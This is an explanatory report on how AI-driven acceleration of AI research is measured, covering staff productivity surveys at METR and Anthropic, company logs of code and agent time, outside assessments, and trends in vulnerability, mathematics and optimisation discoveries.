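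The median estimate was a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on the question. METR expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. For example, if an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the speed gain for the week is at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website adds almost nothing to the research. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger.

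METR also asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to what developers in METR's trial believed at about that time, although the trial measured a slowdown. The agreement suggests that people remember their old impressions fairly well, but those impressions may have been wrong.

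### Checking the answers

Comparing answers to the value questions provides a partial check on their consistency. A person who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half of its value in one month without AI, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected the question about copies to give the highest figures, since several people sharing one person's job lose time to coordination, but the answers did not clearly show this. People who gave a high answer to one value question tended to give high answers to the others, though the correlations were only moderate.

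METR gave each response points for signs of carelessness, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind, and removed the worst 10 of 359 responses. Only about a third of respondents showed no such signs, and the most common problem was an impossible division of working time. A stricter or looser cut-off barely changes most of the main results. These checks can catch people who contradict themselves but not people who are consistently too optimistic.

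METR also asked people what they would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for one month. The median answer was 29% of a month's salary, which seems broadly compatible with a large gain in value. METR considers this weak evidence. It had Claude estimate the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some people offered more than their estimated pay. An employee's offer may also be a poor measure of the work's value, because most of the benefit goes to the employer.

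METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the trial in which developers misjudged AI's effect. If that made their answers more accurate, most other respondents' answers are too high. But the staff may have lowered their estimates too much, or AI may be less useful for their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

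METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described AI doing things that METR doubted the agents of the time could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The other two gave too little detail to judge. The review did not clearly support any of the seven claims, but seven extreme answers are weak evidence about the accuracy of the median.

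### Staff surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. It reports that the 132 engineers and researchers it surveyed in August 2025 said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive, on average. The productivity question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered bands such as "20-40% more done in the same time", so the 50% is approximate. Staff also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Much of the extra output may therefore have been work that nobody had considered worth the effort.

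The survey for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 had only 16 respondents. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes their estimates, which ranged from 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Without the single answer of 700%, the mean would have been about 115%.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes on a new model's abilities and risks, had earlier reported an average of about fourfold without giving the sample size or the question.

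| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 staff | How much more they got done in the same time | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Productivity gain | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Output on projects they would have done anyway | Median about 4 times |
| METR, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed | Median 3 times |
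| METR, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value | Medians of 1.4 to 2 times |

Anthropic's figures rise from 1.5 to 4 in seven months. Better models probably explain some of the rise, but the question and the mix of staff also changed, so the three results do not form a reliable trend.

### A risk judgement based on 16 people

The 16 people who assessed Opus 4.6 also supplied much of the evidence for a conclusion in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's models had by then reached the top of most of its automated tests, so the conclusion depended mainly on whether staff thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

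METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with this survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is far from a very low risk, they would all have chosen that answer.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff in the survey that their responses were one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, but did not contact those who had given the lower answer. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that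 one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no.

METR's broader objection was that AI could greatly speed up AI research without completely replacing any researcher. For example, AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction. A survey about complete replacement would miss this. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though it removed nothing.

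For Mythos Preview, Anthropic put similar questions to 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not question them further this time, though it suspected the numbers would fall if it did. It based its decision mainly on everyday experience with the model, which it admitted was hard for outsiders to check. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a longer staff survey on Mythos Preview found that most respondents did not expect it to replace an entry-level researcher, but thought it could probably manage well-defined, week-long tasks.

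### The dispute over the fourfold figure

Redwood Research doubts that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. It takes the claim to mean that the company would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In Redwood's model, this would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic's risk policy treats as dramatic acceleration.

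If Redwood Research believed the fourfold figure, it would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, and to match people at AI research in 2.5 years instead of five. Its own low-confidence guess is that AI was equivalent to speeding up all the staff's work about 1.55 times. By the same formula, that would make AI progress about 18% faster, so two years of progress would take about 20 months, compared with 14 months if the fourfold figure were right.

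Anthropic's later statements fit the lower estimate somewhat better. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave no new survey figure, but described AI's effect as "well short" of a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The company's August risk report again put the speed-up in its research at less than double, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These statements do not rule out a true fourfold gain, because a speed-up of 1.75 times is also less than a doubling. They are also Anthropic's own judgements, and outsiders cannot see most of the data behind them.

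Individuals can gain a lot while the company gains only modestly, because computing power for testing ideas is limited. Anthropic also reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

Averages can also mislead because individual speed-ups don't determine how much faster the work as a whole goes, as a commenter on Redwood Research's post pointed out. Suppose two people each do half of a project, one after the other, and AI makes one of them 16 times as fast but doesn't help the other. Their average speed-up is fourfold by the geometric mean, which Anthropic used, but the project finishes only 1.9 times as fast. Someone replied to the comment, accepting the general point but doubting that it was the main reason for the gap.

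Some of the extra work may also be worth less than the time it seems to save. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's software, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work would not have happened without AI, so counting it as four years of saved labour would greatly overstate the gain.

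The poll's wording was meant to exclude such cases by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway. If people understood the question and answered accurately, their gain in value should have been at least fourfold, because uplift in value is normally at least as large as uplift on old tasks. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. People may also have counted extra tasks within a project, such as additional charts or tests, as part of its output.

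Impressions of what AI contributed can also change quickly. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic checked these claims, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach specified by a person. Anthropic checked only the impressive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff had underrated. Even so, the poll took place while people were still forming their view of the model, which is a good reason to think the fourfold estimate was too high.

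### Designing better surveys

METR mainly advises AI companies to ask about value, carefully defined, instead of speed. Redwood Research also recommends that they publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. Its post distinguishes making everyone four times as fast from making the company four times as large, which would help much less. A respondent who says "four times" without a definition could mean either, or that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

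METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity within the company, because they are closer to decisions about whether AI is worth its cost. Managers may be better able to judge whether a whole project finished sooner, but those who approved the spending may want to believe it was worthwhile. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand the different definitions and are interested in forecasting, even if they are not typical of the staff. It would also prefer an outside organisation to run the same survey at several companies.

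METR wants to survey the same people again. In March 2027 it could compare each person's reported gain with the forecast they made a year earlier. It could also ask them to recall their gain in March 2026 and compare that with what they said at the time. If many people who reported a doubling in 2026 later remembered a much smaller gain, that would be evidence that people overestimate their gains from new tools at first. METR's survey and Anthropic's staff surveys all ended by the end of April 2026, so they also need repeating for the stronger models released since, such as Claude Mythos 5 in June.

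METR also suggests giving respondents a reason to answer carefully. Researchers would ask people what payment they would accept for losing their AI tools for a month, then take the tools away from some of them. If those people were chosen at random, the survey would also be a small randomised trial, and researchers could compare what people thought AI was worth with what they achieved without it.

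## Internal records of AI companies

AI companies routinely log code changes, agent sessions and experiments, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from these logs. The logs are good evidence of work share because they cover most of the work and don't depend on anyone's memory or impressions. They are weaker evidence of counterfactual contribution because each quantity they record can change while the pace of research stays the same.

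| Record | What it counts | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged | Lines added to the company's shared code | Longer code, or code that nobody needed before |
| Agent running time | Hours during which agents are active | Slower agents, or several agents trying the same task |
| Tokens | Pieces of text that models process | Wordier models |
| Experiments per researcher | Runs that each person starts | More computing power, or smaller experiments |
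| Success rate | Share of sessions in which the agent did what the user asked | Easier or harder requests |
| Interventions | Times a person corrected or redirected an agent | Less careful supervision |

### Shares of code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to the company's article *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% counts only lines that reached production and could be traced to Claude by Anthropic's software. It probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other programs, not people. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

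The total amount of code rose, so the 80% reflects more than Claude taking over most of the typing. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026 as Claude worked for longer without supervision.

For an engineer who merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand, the two figures together imply 800 lines a day now, at least 640 of them written by Claude. That leaves up to 160 lines, more than the engineer wrote by hand in 2024. People seem unlikely to be writing more code by hand now, and one employee reported having written none for about five months. Much of the remainder is probably Claude's untraced code or the output of other programs.

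Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code. But many of its staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code until late 2025 and only about as good by mid-2026. Outside AI companies, the amount of code is also growing, probably much faster than software is improving. The code-hosting site GitHub received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year.

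Kwa, the METR researcher who converted the eightfold increase into a research speed-up, still argues for taking the increase seriously. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and each project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, even instantaneous coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of code they need. An eightfold increase therefore means that extra code can partly replace other work, or that much of the extra code is of little use. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. A reader of Kwa's post suggested a less optimistic explanation, that when code is easier to produce, a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

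Later figures are less precise. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code. That wording doesn't show whether the share had risen since May.

### Agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, compares the running time of agents in the company's research organisation with the time humans work there. OpenAI adds up the agents' running time, converts it into eight-hour days and divides it by the number of human workdays. The agents' total was below the human total until June 2026, but by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of "effort" for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 agent-hours, and that the count includes subagents,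 which other agents start. A researcher would reach 24.8 agent-hours by keeping four agents busy for a little over six hours.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for every human day. But OpenAI measured time, and agent time can be worth much more or much less than human time. An agent that does a person's eight-hour job in half an hour adds only a sixteenth of an agent-workday, although it saves a full human workday. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds a full agent-workday. If a new model did all the same jobs in half the time, the figure would fall from 3.1 to 1.55, even though AI's contribution would not shrink.

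Agent time and the human workday together come to 4.1 times the human workday, but research would go 4.1 times as fast only if an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, agents could do every kind of work that people do, and labour were the only thing limiting research. Even if the first two conditions held, 4.1 times as much labour would speed up research by a factor of only about 2.2 when compute stays the same, assuming Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to be slower than its usage figures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and compute limits how many ideas they can test.

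Usage also varies widely between people, which the average does not show. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference (computing to run models) per day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI has also reported that by June, users at the 99th percentile within the company regularly ran its coding agent, Codex, for more than 60 agent-hours a day. If two researchers in a group of ten ran 9.5 agent-workdays each and the other eight ran 1.5 each, the average would be 3.1, but most of the group would be running less than half of that. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

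The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than running time. Experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026 and in August reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown significantly. If each person had twice as much compute, running twice as many experiments would not be evidence that AI had an effect. Adjusting for compute would help, but the adjusted number could still rise if researchers split large experiments into smaller ones.

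A less obvious record is how often researchers ask one another for help. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This is fairly convincing evidence that agents now provide some of the help that colleagues used to give, partly because nobody had a reason to distort these numbers.

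### Which stages researchers delegate

To see what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens with a taxonomy from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks they involve, which economists use to study automation. Its descriptions are too broad for AI research. One task of computer scientists, for example, is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI therefore listed more than 60 tasks at leading AI companies and grouped them into six categories:

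- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training and tests, maintain hardware and serve models to users.
- Analyse experiments, models, their deployment and work from outside the company.
- Communicate findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each category contains narrower groups of tasks. "Run", for example, consists of monitoring runs, operating hardware and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI tried to split a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times.

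In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents mostly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August, they used agents more in every category, especially for technical help and for monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the agents' output. This suggests that researchers delegate much of the work of writing code and running experiments but still make most of the decisions themselves.

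Tokens are a poor measure of who makes decisions, though. Cancelling a project takes one sentence, while the code for its replacement may take 100,000 tokens. Planning could therefore be a tiny share of tokens even if AI made every decision in the company. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence. A sample of important decisions, with a record of who first proposed each one, would be better still.

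Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that a list of today's human tasks may miss how future systems make progress. For example, AI systems might never need to write summary memos for one another, so automating that task could prove unimportant.

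Anthropic published a similar figure on 17 September 2026, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that none of the work was rated fully autonomous. If "leads" means the same as on Epoch AI's scale, people still supervised and approved the work in that 26%. The figure is compatible with Claude writing more than 80% of the code, because writing code is only one of many research tasks. The share also depends on how much each task counts. If all tasks count equally, a status memo counts as much as the decision to start a large training run.

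The *ZGCM-1* team published less data but was more transparent. Its paper includes all 99 ratings that nine core contributors gave to 11 tasks on an autonomy scale from L1 to L5. The team then agreed on L4 for deployment and for running and monitoring experiments, L2 for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, and L3 for everything else. This resembles the pattern at OpenAI, where agents also do more of the execution than the planning.

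Contributors also disagreed in their individual ratings of the same project. One rated no task below L3, while another rated only three tasks L3 or higher. For acquiring data, six contributors chose L4, two chose L2 and one chose L1, and the team settled on L3, which none of them had chosen. Colleagues who built the same model can differ by three levels, so a one-level difference between two companies' ratings may reflect only who did the rating.

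### Success rates and interventions

Success rates come closer to measuring whether agents do useful work. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes of researchers' sessions with agents, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

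An intervention can be anything from "keep going" to the idea that solved the problem, so counting interventions doesn't measure how much people contributed. OpenAI also calculated this share from successful tasks only, which leaves out tasks that failed despite human help. The success rates exclude sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If 60 of 100 sessions succeed, 20 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

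Anthropic has another copy of Claude judge each session, and counts the session as a success only if the agent clearly did the task without corrections. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Anthropic's rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI can count a task as successful even if a person stepped in. The judging copy of Claude may also overlook mistakes that it would make itself. And staff choose which tasks to give Claude, so the rate can rise because they have learned what it does well, or fall because they have started giving it more ambitious tasks.

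Anthropic also used its session records to test Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%.

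The 64% therefore applies only to moments that Anthropic picked because the person had gone wrong. If researchers go wrong in one in five decisions, a model with these two rates would beat them about 29% of the time overall. Anthropic uses the human choices as a fixed standard for comparing one model with the next, and doesn't claim that the test compares people and models fairly.

Giving every model the same task avoids the problem of a changing workload. At each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure is not a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was.

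### Incentives and outside checks

Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up their research. Rapid automation appeals to investors and recruits. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In September 2026, it announced that it had succeeded, according to its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for frequent human intervention, so OpenAI's claim is consistent with the finding that people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

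A high estimate can also be inconvenient for Anthropic, because its risk policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign. The public version of its August risk report put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", is accurate for 1.97, but a reader could just as easily take it to mean 1.3.

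Companies also choose which results to announce. METR (2026) notes that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes and hard to weigh against human effort. An account of an agent that fixed a training problem in two hours is more useful if the company also reports how many similar problems agents failed to fix. The number of agent-hours is more useful if the company also reports what share of the agents' work staff threw away.

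METR, an outside group, examined some of these records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

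Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

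The access still made a difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone would have had much less reason to believe this was plausible.

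Assessors who work inside a company could check many of its published figures. They could recalculate agent-workdays from the raw logs, see whether the definition had changed between reports, and find out whether the count includes time agents spend waiting. They could also test how reliable the AI judges are by having people judge a random sample of sessions, and ask for a list of abandoned projects as well as successful ones.

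Verifying AI's counterfactual contribution would be much harder, because the logs record only what happened with AI. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to combine it. A company could learn more by giving some teams a new model a few weeks before others, or by studying what happens when its agents are unavailable.

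However, OpenAI's records of a different restriction suggest that staff would adapt to losing their agents. On 7 August 2026, the company limited work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, but a larger allocation to other models made up about 85% of the decline. Researchers who lost their agents would probably also switch to tasks they could still do well. The drop in agents' work during an outage would then overstate the loss to research. An outage of a few days would also be too short to show the effect on projects that take months.

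## Trends in the rate of discovery

A cruder method than studying companies' logs is to count a field's discoveries over several years, regardless of who or what made them. Researchers then look for a trend break, a lasting change in the slope of the series, at about the time capable AI arrived. They use the old trend to estimate what progress would have been without AI. If a field solved ten problems a year through 2025 and 15 in 2026, the estimated effect of AI is five additional problems that year.

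This method captures AI's help to researchers as well as the discoveries AI makes alone. A proof that an AI system found alone adds one to the count, and so does a proof that a mathematician finished sooner after asking a chatbot about a lemma, even if neither paper mentions AI. The main weakness is that a change in the trend could have other causes, such as more hiring or a new technique in the same year. A steady trend can also hide AI's effect, because if the easy discoveries were running out, AI may be the only reason the rate didn't fall.

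It also takes years to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a temporary burst. Suppose a new model can solve 30 of the 100 problems on a list, and people use it to solve all 30 within a year. The number of problems solved per year jumps, then returns to its old level until a better model comes out. After one year, nobody can tell whether the increase will last.

### Software vulnerabilities

In August 2026, METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush applied this method to every public series of discoveries they could find, testing for a change in trend in January 2026. AI agents collected the data, and the researchers warn that errors probably remain. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear change in optimisation.

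A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit. The table shows METR's vulnerability counts for four software producers. The fourth column gives the 2026 count, scaled to a full year, divided by the 2025 count.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data over the internet) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
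| OpenSSL (encrypts internet traffic) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Counting only the vulnerabilities credited to AI would miss most of the rise at Microsoft and Firefox. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities show any sign of AI use, yet the company told customers in July to expect more security fixes because AI was helping defenders find more problems. Even at cURL, people reported 21 vulnerabilities with no sign of AI use in under six months, compared with nine in total in 2025. Some of these finders probably used AI without mentioning it. Others may have searched harder because they feared attackers using AI, which would make AI an indirect cause of their discoveries.

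METR found that discoveries of more severe vulnerabilities generally accelerated less, so a rise in the total number found does not mean a proportional rise in danger averted. cURL is an exception, as its discovered vulnerabilities above the lowest severity level rose from two in 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026, but only three of those 14 were marked as involving AI.

The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has also grown much more slowly. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 10% more exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of known vulnerabilities rose 45%. Attackers may have little use for many of the new vulnerabilities, but it is too early to tell because they often start exploiting a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

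The rise could be temporary. Most of these flaws had been in the code for some time, in some cases for years, and each fix leaves one fewer to find. But people and AI systems keep writing new code with new flaws.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians submitted 377 combinatorics papers to arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July. The monthly average in 2025 was 368, so nearly all of the growth came between January and July. METR treats this count only as a starting point.

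Lists of open problems are better evidence, but most are short. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had solved four of the 18 problems on Steve Smale's 1998 list for the 21st century. In 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to another, the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians had solved only one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems when METR collected its data. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, had 17 solutions, 13 of them from 2010 or earlier and none credited to AI.

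The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems is more useful, because mathematicians had been solving its problems at a steady rate of just under two a year. Between Green's revision in December 2025 and METR's study in mid-August, three more results appeared. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled problem 44, OpenAI's Astra settled half of problem 100, and Ma, Tang and Xu settled problem 90. METR rightly called this weak evidence of a speedup. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, the chance of three or more in seven and a half months would be about 11%. Excluding the half-solved problem, the chance of two or more would be about 32%.

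The Erdős problems are far more numerous, but Bloom's website doesn't reliably date their solutions, so METR used the year of the paper that the site cites for each one. The resulting series rises in 2026, as expected after dozens of AI solutions. It also rises in 2024, for which METR has no good explanation. The website had revived interest in the problems since 2023, which may have caused the 2024 rise. If so, that rise had little to do with AI.

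The results of autumn 2026 make METR's verdict on mathematics look too cautious. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on Smale's list, the Clay Institute's list and David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems. The proof counts as one discovery, although it removes a problem from all three lists. At least two problems on Smale's list have been solved in 2026, compared with four in the previous 27 years. At the earlier rate, the probability of two or more solutions in a year would be about 1%.

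Two other major results don't appear in any of these counts. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is as hard as solving the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check. OpenAI also proved that L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory. Complexity theorists had worked on both questions for years, but neither is on the lists METR used. Adding them now would bias the count, because we would be choosing problems we already know AI has solved.

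Famous open problems are clearly being solved faster, and there is little doubt that AI is the cause, because AI systems produced much or all of the proofs. It is less certain how much the rest of mathematics has sped up. AI companies choose famous problems partly because solving them attracts attention, so lists of these problems probably overstate the acceleration in ordinary mathematics.

### Optimisation

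For optimisation, METR collected seven series that measure how efficiently a program or method does a fixed job.

| Series | What it measures | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | Regular records since September 2025 | Five contributions, a small share of the gains |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | Latest record cut the time by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds | The latest record |
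| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One change, which made it 0.6% faster |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for planning problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in four yearly releases | None |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to standard planning problems | Most improvements in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia | No record since October 2023 | None |
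| Matrix multiplication | Proved limit on the number of steps | Almost no change since 2010 | None |

The last series concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians have proved that roughly n^ω steps are enough, and lowered the exponent ω from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. By 2024 it was 2.371339. AI has found better methods for tables of particular sizes, but these do not lower ω.

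METR was surprised to find no bend in the trend. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple AI system had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. But people also set records regularly, so AI bends the trend only if its records come more often or are larger than those people would have set. METR found that the recent CIFAR-10 records were not unusually large.

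Some of the series could also fail to show a real acceleration. Gurobi publishes one figure a year, so its data cannot yet show a change that began in January 2026. Progress in nanoGPT was slight from January to August 2025 and steady afterwards. This looks like an acceleration compared with early 2025 but not with 2024. Some of the later records may also involve AI that nobody credited.

### Why the fields differ

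METR suggests that differences in spending, difficulty, secrecy or data quality could explain why the fields differ. Its data do not show which matters most, but some of these explanations fit certain series poorly.

Secrecy probably hides some progress in research on AI itself. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up one operation in training the Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI said that GPT‑5.6 Sol had helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient. Neither improvement would appear in a public series, and companies have good reason to leave others unannounced. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help with building frontier AI systems, which could slow outsiders' progress. But secrecy does not explain the flat lines for chess programs or matrix multiplication, where people have strong incentives to publish improvements.

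Poor data can't explain much either, because the line is still straight for Stockfish, which has perhaps the cleanest data in the study. Testers run each development version through 20,000 games against the same opponent, on the same machine and with the same time limit.

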